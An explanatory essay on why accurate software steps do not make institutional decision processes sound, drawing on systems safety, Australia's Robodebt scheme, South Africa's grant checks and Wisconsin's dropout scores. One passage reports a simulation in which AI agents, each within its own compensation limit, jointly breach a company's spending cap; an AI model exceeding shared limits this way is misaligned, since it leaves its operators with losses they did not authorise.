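# Does good performance on one task show that the surrounding institutional process is sound?

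## What it means for a task to be done well and for a process to be sound

Welfare offices, schools, hospitals, courts and police forces reach decisions about people in several steps, and software now carries out many of those steps. A program may score a defendant's risk of missing a court date, match a face to a photograph or answer a patient's question. Researchers and vendors usually measure how well the program does its one step, but the outcome for the people affected depends on all the steps together.

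Good performance on one task is evidence about that step, but it does not by itself show that the surrounding process is sound. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on what comes before and after the step, whether the institution had the legal power to act as it did, and what happens to any mistakes.

### The terms, and a benefits office

A component task is the single step a tool performs, such as scoring a risk or matching a face. The institutional process includes all the rules, data, people, tools and remedies an institution uses to reach and correct decisions. A handoff is a point in that process where one person or system passes information to the next. Human review is a check by a person who can change or reject a tool's output before it takes effect. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people.

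A sound process achieves its purpose, has a valid legal basis, and finds and corrects its own errors. It has to do all three.

Imagine an office that pays a rent supplement to households with incomes below a set line. Its software reads claimants' payslips and adds up their income correctly in 99 of 100 cases. The process could still fail without changing that accuracy. Suppose the office sends payments to bank details it last updated five years ago. Much of the money then never reaches the tenants, who fall into arrears, so the process fails to achieve its purpose. Or suppose the law excludes a disability allowance from income, but managers told the programmers to include it. The software then adds correctly, but the office turns away people who are legally entitled to help. Or suppose one of the software's rare errors is to attach a stranger's payslip to a claim. If the office gives claimants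 no way to see or dispute the figure, the error is never corrected.

These tests hold software to no higher standard than people already apply to public administration. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan reject the common defence that a program need only beat a human at the same judgement. Institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's judgement. They also use formal rules, assigned roles and a chance to challenge the result, and automation can remove those protections. Consistency does not replace them. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but has no good reason for the choices. Governments often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their rules, but private firms have no equivalent general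 duty, so the test of legal basis is less demanding for a lender than for a ministry.

The same chapter includes a real case from benefits administration. An automated assessment for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems. One assessor recorded none because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was accurate, but the form had no place to record the amputation, which was the relevant fact.

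### Good parts and good wholes

Logicians call the step from "every part is good" to "the whole is good" the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team that may be poor even though every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together.

Some inferences from parts to whole do hold. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives two conditions for such an inference. The property must be absolute, meaning that it can be established without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions. "Light" fails the first, since a light part and a light machine are judged by different standards. "Poisonous" fails the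 second, since sodium and chlorine are poisonous but the table salt they form is not. "Good" fails both, and so does "sound". Developers judge a risk score against past outcomes, while a court might judge the office using it against a statute, and the office's soundness also depends on how its steps connect.

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated workplaces in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, share the work of a business. In one of them, five service roles, including support, billing and customer retention, deal in turn with the same customer, and each may issue compensation up to its own limit. Suppose that limit is $50 and company policy caps the total for one customer at $120. If three agents each grant $50, they all obey their own limits, but the company pays out $150, which breaks the policy. The customer's problem is solved, so a count of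 completed tasks would record a success. Ma and colleagues therefore score task completion separately from breaches of the shared rule. Their simulations show that the failure can arise and recur, but not how common it is in real firms.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

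Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed during its descent. The landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that signals of this kind would mean touchdown, so they wrote a program that shut off the engines on receiving them. The program did this while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

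The software's requirements were wrong, which could be called a fault in the software. On Leveson's definitions it is a fault in the system's design, since a component fails only when it does not perform its specified function. Under either description, nobody could have found the problem by testing the program against its requirements. Someone had to compare the behaviour of the legs with the logic of the engine control. Only a person who has already studied the whole system can write a task description detailed enough to guarantee a good overall result.

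A system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson's chemical plant makes its product without interruption while it releases toxins into the neighbourhood. Her later paper, *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but not equally safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that employees can also compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production targets.

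### Where the analyst draws the boundary

If soundness depends on connections, a study that omits them cannot detect when they fail. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call this mistake the framing trap, which they define as a "failure to model the entire system" over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. They were criticizing computer scientists, themselves included, who treated fairness as a property of an algorithm.

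An analyst can choose among three boundaries, or frames, for an analysis. Within the algorithmic frame, the analyst checks how well outputs match the labels in the data. The data frame also includes the choice of inputs and labels, so the analyst can check whether the data are biased. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

For pretrial risk scores, the narrower boundaries leave out the judge's decision. The tool estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but the justice system's output is a judge's decision to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A developer may promise that a given set of thresholds will keep racial disparity in treatment below some figure. That promise assumes that judges follow the score, which they do inconsistently. Suppose the tool labels 30% of defendants in each of two groups as high risk.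 If judges detain everyone with that label in one group, only half of those with it in the other, and nobody else, the detention rates are 30% and 15%, a disparity that comes from the judges' decisions.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, provide notation for the wider frame. Data about a person (X) yield a risk score (R), which the institution turns into an assessment (Ŷ), such as a "high risk" label. The assessment informs a decision (D), which affects the outcome (Y). Throughout, a policy (Z) determines who sees the score and what they may do about it. An accuracy study compares R or Ŷ with Y and leaves out D and Z, even though the score can affect the outcome only through the decision.

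For language models, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put a similar point as an equation:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the system in use. M is the model's trained weights. S is the scaffolding developers put around the model: instructions, memory, document search, tools and the screen the user sees. C is the context, which covers the users, the kind of work and the oversight arrangements.

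Suppose two hospitals use the same model to advise on drug interactions. Hospital A passes each question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Hospital B adds a layer that requires the model to collect the patient's medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems respond differently to the same question, but a test of the model alone gives one score for both, so it cannot distinguish them. In statistical terms, M does not identify B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

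Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how much S and C matter in practice, which the algebra leaves open. They put three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) into four kinds of scaffolding and collected 180 transcripts. Two trained coders, who did not know which scaffolding had produced each transcript, rated how much the reply helped a user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions written to encourage such help raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 in all four kinds of scaffolding. Llama's scores changed little and were highest when it ran as a plain chatbot. So testing the scaffolding on one model would not have predicted its effect on another, just as testing a model alone does not predict how the whole system will perform. With 60 transcripts per model, the experiment could have missed small effects, and the ratings cover only the text of the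 replies, not whether users caught any errors.

A fair objection to the equation is that model tests are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, whereas every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that these tests are a useful proxy for capability, and they propose standard scaffolds to make tests of whole systems comparable. Their argument rules out any guarantee that a model that tests well will perform well in deployment, but the two could still be correlated. A hospital that replaces one model with another while keeping its software, staff and patients the same holds S and C nearly constant, so it can learn a good deal from comparing the two models within its own system.

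### The arithmetic of a chain

Return to the rent supplement, and suppose that a claim succeeds only if three things happen. The software must read the documents correctly, the caseworker must then make the right decision, and the money must then arrive in time. Take the chances as 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, each one conditional on success so far. The chance that all three happen is the product:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.399

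Because the later figures are conditional, multiplying them is exact even if the steps are not independent. An office with a 95% accurate reader gives the right result to two in five eligible households.

| Situation | Reading | Decision | Payment | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.399 |
| Better reading | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.416 |
| Perfect reading | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.420 |
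| Better decisions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.513 |
| Better reading, less careful decisions | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.386 |

Raising the reader's figure to 0.99 removes four fifths of its errors but raises the figure for the whole process by less than two percentage points. Even a perfect reader could not raise it above 0.42, whereas raising the caseworkers' figure to 0.90 brings it to 0.513. Improving the step that already works best can add the least to the whole process, and that step is often the one where software is used.

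In the last row, the caseworkers trust the improved reader more and check less, so their own figure falls to 0.65. The process is now worse than before, even though the component is better. Whether this happens depends on the people in a particular office, not on the arithmetic, and only observing that office can settle it.

The product also measures only purpose, so if the rule behind the decisions is unlawful, a higher figure means the office applies that rule to more people.

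### A weak part in a sound process

A sound process also doesn't show that every task within it is done well. Logicians call the mistake of inferring this the fallacy of division. An investigative team can be excellent even though some essential members do administrative work and no research. Leveson makes the same point about engineering. A fail-safe device may break often without hurting anyone, because its designers made sure it fails into a harmless state. Operators who depart from written procedure are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so.

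Suppose that a tool gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and that two reviewers check every output, each catching 80% of the errors that reach them. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The first reviewer catches 80 and leaves 20. The second catches 16 of those and leaves 4, so 0.4% of all outputs are still wrong:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004

A tool with a 2% error rate and no review would leave five times as many mistakes, so ranking the two arrangements by the tool's accuracy would put them in the wrong order.

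The example assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and don't introduce new ones. It also assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, 2% remain. Extra safeguards can also cause harm. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an additional safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

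### What performance on one step does show

Component tests are still useful. When a process has no second route to the right answer, every step must work adequately, and the process cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step. If the payslip reader worked 30% of the time and nobody corrected its errors, the office could serve at most 30% of claimants properly. In such a process, a component test can be enough to reject a tool that scores poorly, and it helps identify which tools are worth examining further.

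Medicine has worked with this asymmetry for decades. In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury arranged the evidence for medical imaging in six levels: technical image quality, diagnostic accuracy, effects on the doctor's diagnosis, effects on treatment, patient outcomes, and costs and benefits for society. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a review, summarises the scheme as holding that efficacy at a lower level is necessary but not sufficient for efficacy at a higher one. Most research addresses the lower levels. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) examined the published evidence for 173 AI products on the European market up to March 2023. Of the 421 papers that were new since their group's previous count, 57% measured the software's accuracy on its own, and about 24% assessed any higher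 level, from radiologists' judgements to costs. Large trials of breast screening software have appeared since.

A new test can help patients without being more accurate than the old one, for example by being cheaper, quicker or easier to reach. Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of the bodies that advise health systems on which technologies to adopt. The seven bodies with the most detailed guidance on tests agree that accuracy alone does not establish a benefit, because the result also has to change how doctors manage patients, and that change has to improve health.

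All seven bodies prefer what some of them call end-to-end evidence. An end-to-end evaluation follows cases from entry into the process to their final result, including any corrections. Its endpoint, the result used to judge success, is the patient's health rather than the test's accuracy. It also needs a comparison with the process the institution would have used without the tool. Such studies are scarce, and a later section, "How to test a whole process", covers their design. Several of the bodies accept a substitute they call linked evidence. Reviewers combine a study of the test's accuracy with separate studies of the treatment that follows, then estimate the likely effect on health by argument or calculation. Component performance is one link in this chain, and it supports that estimate if the other links have evidence of their own and concern similar patients.

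A tool's good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. Raji and colleagues cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reported score was above 0.80 on a standard measure of how well a program distinguishes patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it on other patients, it missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

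Sometimes, though, a good prediction is nearly all that a decision needs. Raji and colleagues borrow the example of an umbrella. Everyone knows that umbrellas keep off the rain, so someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast. In harder cases, the effect of acting is unknown. They write this effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average difference between outcomes with and without the action for people with characteristics X. When an institution already knows that difference and can reliably carry out the action, a more accurate prediction should lead to better results. When it does not know the difference, it can use the prediction to identify whom to worry about, but it still won't know whether its help will do them any good.

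## Robodebt: correct arithmetic applied to an invalid rule

In one version of the imaginary benefits office, the software added correctly, but managers had told the programmers to count money that the law excluded. An Australian federal government scheme that became known as Robodebt had a similar defect. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they reported, and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of recipients.

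### From tax record to debt

Australian law tied these benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how the department took a person's income figure from the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period, a method known as income averaging. It compared the averaged figure with the income the person had reported at the time. Where the two differed, it looked for a possible overpayment and required the person to explain the discrepancy. If the person did not supply enough information, the department determined that they owed a specified sum. It collected the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors. People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals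 Tribunal, which reviewed officials' decisions.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, in which she earns nothing. Her average is:

(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) ÷ 26 = 1,000

The division is correct, but the department assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, although she earned nothing in those fortnights and reported that truthfully.

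To see how a debt follows, take a made-up benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. With no income, the woman is entitled to the full A$500. With an income of A$1,000, she would be entitled to only A$100:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100

The department therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, which comes to A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. She actually owes nothing.

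The table compares her with two other people who earned the same A$26,000 over the year. All three claimed the made-up benefit for the last 13 fortnights and reported no income while they were on it.

| Earnings per fortnight before benefits | Earnings per fortnight on benefits | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,600 | A$400 | A$1,300 | A$5,200 |
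| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

The program starts from the same yearly total for all three people, so it calculates the same debt for each. That debt is right only for the third person, whose earnings were even.

A more accurate calculator would not have changed the last column, because the arithmetic was already correct. The department had a yearly total of earnings, but the law required it to use the earnings for each fortnight. It needed different information, such as payslips, and had to stop treating an average as proof.

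Averaging might still have been useful for choosing whom to ask. Some people who received letters had been overpaid. The later court settlement has a category for people whose debts, recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the sum the government had collected from them. A discrepancy between two records is a good reason to ask a question, but the department turned any unexplained discrepancy into a debt. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the person, who had to show that they had not earned money in a particular fortnight. Someone who had kept no payslips might be unable to do so.

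### The warnings

Government lawyers had pointed out the legal problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to their advice, and Beach quotes its account. In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, consulted its in-house lawyers. They replied that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

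In February 2015 the Department of Human Services gave two ministers this advice in a memorandum and told them the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the memorandum. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet. They left out the legal risk and any mention of averaging, said no legislation was required, and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet approved the plan as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the income matching.

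The legal advice reached the ministers but not Cabinet. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. A senior official in his own department could have told him that the department had dropped its objection because Human Services had ostensibly given up the idea of averaging.

Once the scheme was running, the tribunal raised the same problem. Beach records that it rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous decisions, but the government kept the scheme going. This was partly because an appeal decides only one person's debt. If 1,000 people appealed against averaged debts and all of them won, the department would cancel those debts, but its software would go on producing new ones by the same method. The decisions could change the method only if someone with authority over the scheme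 treated them as evidence about the rule and acted on them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme discussed the tribunal, the lawyers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". Officials and ministers weakened some of these checks. The commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind an Ombudsman's report on the scheme. It also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The commission considered the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

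### Debts, repayments and compensation

Beach puts the total unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The court's figure of 433,000 covers only people against whom the government had asserted unlawful debts.

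According to the same statement, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. Lawyers had begun a class action that November, and the government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview hosted by Australia's financial regulator, reports that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging, and that Morrison, by then Prime Minister, apologised. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. It also declared that decisions relying solely on averaged tax data were invalid, subject to certain circumstances, according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a barristers' note.

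The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the income rules in the Social Security Act. It also made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class action used these documents to seek to reopen the 2021 settlement so that they could bring a claim of misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by knowingly or recklessly acting beyond their powers, while knowing that this will cause harm or being reckless about the risk that it will.

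The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, made up of A$475 million for the people affected, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the distribution. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment, of A$1,750 or A$1,000, and an individual assessment of their losses. The scheme also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying individual claims by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the averaging stopped.

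The settlement left personal liability undecided. The claim concerned the holders of five senior posts in the two departments, and no trial tested what each of them knew. But Beach thought the government's liability for its officials' conduct would have been easy to establish, and that the case for misfeasance grew stronger from 2017. The scheme also failed to save money, which was its purpose. The government cancelled the debts, and the two settlements together could cost it A$660.5 million.

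### South Africa: deposits counted as income

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to working-age adults whose income is below R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants against government databases and asks banks how much money has entered the applicants' accounts. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged both checks, and in January 2025 Judge Twala held them unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

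The bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever its purpose. Suppose an unemployed man receives R500 from his brother to pass on to their mother, and borrows R200 from a neighbour. The bank correctly reports deposits of R700, the program correctly finds that this exceeds R624, and the agency refuses him the grant for that month. Under Twala's reading of the regulations, he had no income. Income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. Financial support, the other kind of money that counts, must be regular, benefit the recipient and be something the recipient has a legal right to receive.

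Better arithmetic would not have corrected the mistakes made in Australia or South Africa. In Australia, income averaging attributed earnings to fortnights in which people had earned nothing. In South Africa, the money was real, but the agency misinterpreted its legal status.

The database checks were also faulty because people stayed on the records of the tax, student aid or unemployment insurance authorities after their circumstances had changed. Both sides accepted that these records were unreliable. The applicants cited a 2021 report by a university research unit, which estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The unit inferred this figure from the age of the unemployment records and the rate at which people move in and out of work, so it is weaker evidence than a review of actual refusals would be. Current records would have reduced these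 errors, but they would not have helped the man with R700 in his account, because his bank record was already accurate.

He also had little chance of correcting the result. The regulations barred people from submitting information on appeal that was not in their original application, and the online-only application form had no place for extra documents. The government conceded in court that this kind of appeal was too narrow, and Twala struck out the ban on new evidence. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Appeal, the applicants were citing a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The rejection rate alone cannot show how many of the refusals were wrong.

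The government defended the checks mainly by citing cost and fraud. The National Treasury argued that any public benefit needs safeguards against people who are not entitled to it, and that bank records prove a person's income more reliably than any other method. If the agency ignored gifts and loans, the Treasury said, the grant could cost up to R60 billion more a year. Twala agreed that a programme of this size carries a serious risk of abuse. But he found that the government had kept the checks to reduce the number of beneficiaries, and he did not accept that saving money justified excluding people who qualified.

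GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the government's lawyers added that Twala had intruded on spending decisions that belong to the executive. The Treasury now estimated that what the applicants wanted would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that they were asking for small increases closer to inflation. He said that if the government could not afford so many beneficiaries, it should openly change the criteria instead of using databases that exclude people who meet them.

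The Supreme Court of Appeal has not yet ruled, and the appeal suspended Twala's orders (Daily Maverick, 2026). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Department of Social Development told Parliament on 25 November 2026 that it could not finalise a policy to replace the grant until the judgment arrived. About 8 million people receive the grant in the meantime. The legal position is therefore less settled than in Australia, where the government admitted that it lacked a legal basis.

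### What automation added

Both cases can be read as policy failures that have little to do with automation. Australian ministers and officials adopted an unlawful rule and withheld the legal advice from Cabinet, neither of which required software. Averaging a year's income by hand would have been just as unlawful. Twala's definition of income would apply equally to a person reading a bank statement. This reading is right about legality, which is also why better software would not have helped.

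It is less convincing about the amount of harm. To check a case properly, somebody has to obtain payslips and work out what the person earned in each fortnight. If this takes three hours, checking 433,000 people would take about 1.3 million hours, or roughly 800 years of full-time work. A department that had to pay for those hours would have had a strong reason to select its cases carefully. Averaging by computer removed most of that cost, so the department could pursue people on much weaker evidence. The commission noted that the Department of Human Services had averaged incomes before, but never in the way it now proposed.

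Automation also let the department raise debts by the thousand, faster than the tribunal could correct them through individual appeals. The government could cancel the debts with a single decision in 2020 because they all came from the same method. Repairing the other harm is slower, because stress and lost income differ from person to person and the settlement's administrators now have to assess each claim separately.

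The loss of human contact mattered most when people did not reply. They might have moved house, been ill or been unable to find their payslips, but Robodebt treated them the same as people who had no defence. A caseworker who looked at the file of the woman in the example might have noticed that her job ended halfway through the year. In South Africa, where Twala described the bank check as "fully automated", a short conversation could have established that a deposit was a loan.

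Staff might not have prevented the harm, however. Caseworkers told to average income would have reached the same unlawful figure, and the commission described pressure for savings passed down through management in both Australian departments. Nobody applied the same rule by hand for comparison, so the share of the harm caused by automation is unknown.

Automation also brought benefits. Twala accepted that the South African government had acted swiftly in 2020, and more than 16 million people received the grant in its early stages. Herman van Eeden, who represented the social security agency on appeal, said that about 15 million people were on the system and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". This is a strong argument against having officials examine every application, but a weaker one against giving personal help to people the automated process serves badly.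 Brickhill told the court that the order on applications would leave the online system in place and let the minority who could not use it apply in person.

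## Wisconsin's dropout scores: accurate predictions without a proven effect on graduation

The Australian and South African checks applied the wrong rule, but Wisconsin's education agency used software for the sensible purpose of estimating which students might not finish high school. The estimates were fairly accurate, but nobody has shown that they helped more students graduate.

### From score to counsellor

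The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of respondents to a federal survey had such a system. DEWS estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, within four years of starting high school.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of the department's data. They counted more than 40 inputs. Some described the student, such as test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Others described the student's year group, such as its size, average scores and the share of students who were not White. Each year the department trained new models on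 the five most recent year groups with known graduation results.

The result was a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about 3 points. The department labeled students "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate risk" otherwise. With a margin of 3, a score of 74 meant high risk, 77 moderate and 83 low. About 11% of students received the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

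School staff could see the scores by logging in to a state website. The main users were high school counsellors deciding which new ninth-graders needed attention. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advised schools to deal with high-risk students first, but did not require it, and schools could set a different threshold. Schools also chose what help to give, if any, such as tutoring or counselling. The department calls the scores "a starting point for inquiry" on its page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The state supplied the score and the label, in the notation of Raji and colleagues, but left the decision to each school.

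About two thirds of school districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Use was higher in large districts and in those with low graduation rates. Many small rural districts needed the scores less because their teachers already knew the students. A login shows only that somebody opened the page, and the state has no record of what each school then did for each student.

### How well the scores sorted students

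Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade risk labels of about 215,000 students with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students did, as did 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. The state average was about 90%. The dropout scores rated 0.80 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier for the hospital sepsis program.

Those figures can also be described much more harshly. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from a high school near Milwaukee object to the label, and the article reports that nearly three quarters of the predictions were wrong. If the high-risk label is read as a prediction that a student will not graduate on time, it was wrong for roughly 70 of every 100 students who received it. The other 30 or so did not graduate on time, about ten times as many as in a low-risk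 group of the same size. The label therefore predicted individual outcomes poorly but worked well for finding a group that contained many students in difficulty.

The scores also had a flaw that could have changed who got help. They were too low for everyone, but especially for White students. The graduation rate was 80% both for White students with scores of about 35 and for non-White students with scores of about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups faced the same risk. One aim of the system was to improve graduation among disadvantaged students, but Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the flaw had widened the gaps between groups.

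### Students on either side of the line

The difference between 97% and 70% does not measure the effect of the label, because the students differed before anyone labelled them. A useful warning system should shrink that difference, because schools would help some high-risk students graduate, which would make the original predictions look less accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a threshold. Take two students whose scores, with the margin added, come to 78.4 and 78.6. They are almost identical in the data, but the first is high risk and the second moderate. If nothing else changes abruptly at 78.5, a sudden difference in graduation at that point is the effect of the label. In symbols, the effect is:

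τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

Here u is the score plus the margin. Y(high) is 1 if the student would graduate on time with the high-risk label and 0 if not, and Y(moderate) is the same for the moderate label. Nobody can observe both for one student, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold. They also checked that scores did not bunch on one side and that students on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and backgrounds.

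Among 1,888 students within one point of the threshold, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −2.0 to +11.6. Being labeled moderate risk instead of low risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1.

An effect of 5 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,150 would be high risk, and if the estimate held for all of them, the label would lead to about 340 more graduates a year. But the programme may also have had no effect. Zero is well inside the interval, and the estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width of the band around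 the threshold.

The method also measures only the effect of labeling students near the threshold high-risk instead of moderate-risk. The estimate doesn't apply to students with scores of 30, who may have needed different help, and it doesn't compare having the system with having none. If a school gave the same tutoring to students with either label, the estimate would be close to zero even if the tutoring worked.

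### A trial in 73 schools

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using a warning system in 2014–15, while 36 others carried on as usual. The system differed from DEWS. A team of staff in each school followed a seven-step routine, using attendance, grades and suspensions to pick out students and then matching them with help.

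| Result after one year | Schools with the system | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and failed courses were statistically significant. These results are encouraging because both problems often precede dropping out. But the trial ended after one year, so it did not measure graduation, and credits earned, the measure closest to graduation, did not differ significantly. It is unclear why absence fell, since most schools carried out little of the routine, and they offered no more kinds of help than the comparison schools did.

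The Evidence for ESSA guide to school programmes gives the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) its top rating, "strong", because of the result on attendance. A school leader can rely on that rating more for improving attendance than for raising graduation. Perdomo and colleagues say a second randomised trial, in 41 schools over two years, reached similar conclusions.

### Targeting schools instead of students

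Even if the help worked, Wisconsin might not have needed individual scores to decide which students should get it. Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on the same 160,000 students. One used all the available data, while the other used only data about the school, year group and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave the same score to every student in the same year group at the same school. They then tested both models on 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% each ranked as most at risk.

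Of the students chosen using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen using only data on their surroundings. Both rates are far below the state average, so both groups had plenty of room to improve. If help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 7,150 students produces about 358 extra graduates whichever model selects them.

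That equality depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, using the individual model would produce about 350 extra graduates and using the school model about 290. The school model's figure is lower because more of the students it selected would have graduated anyway. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between kinds of student, but their samples were too small to rule out a difference. The students the school model selected also had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

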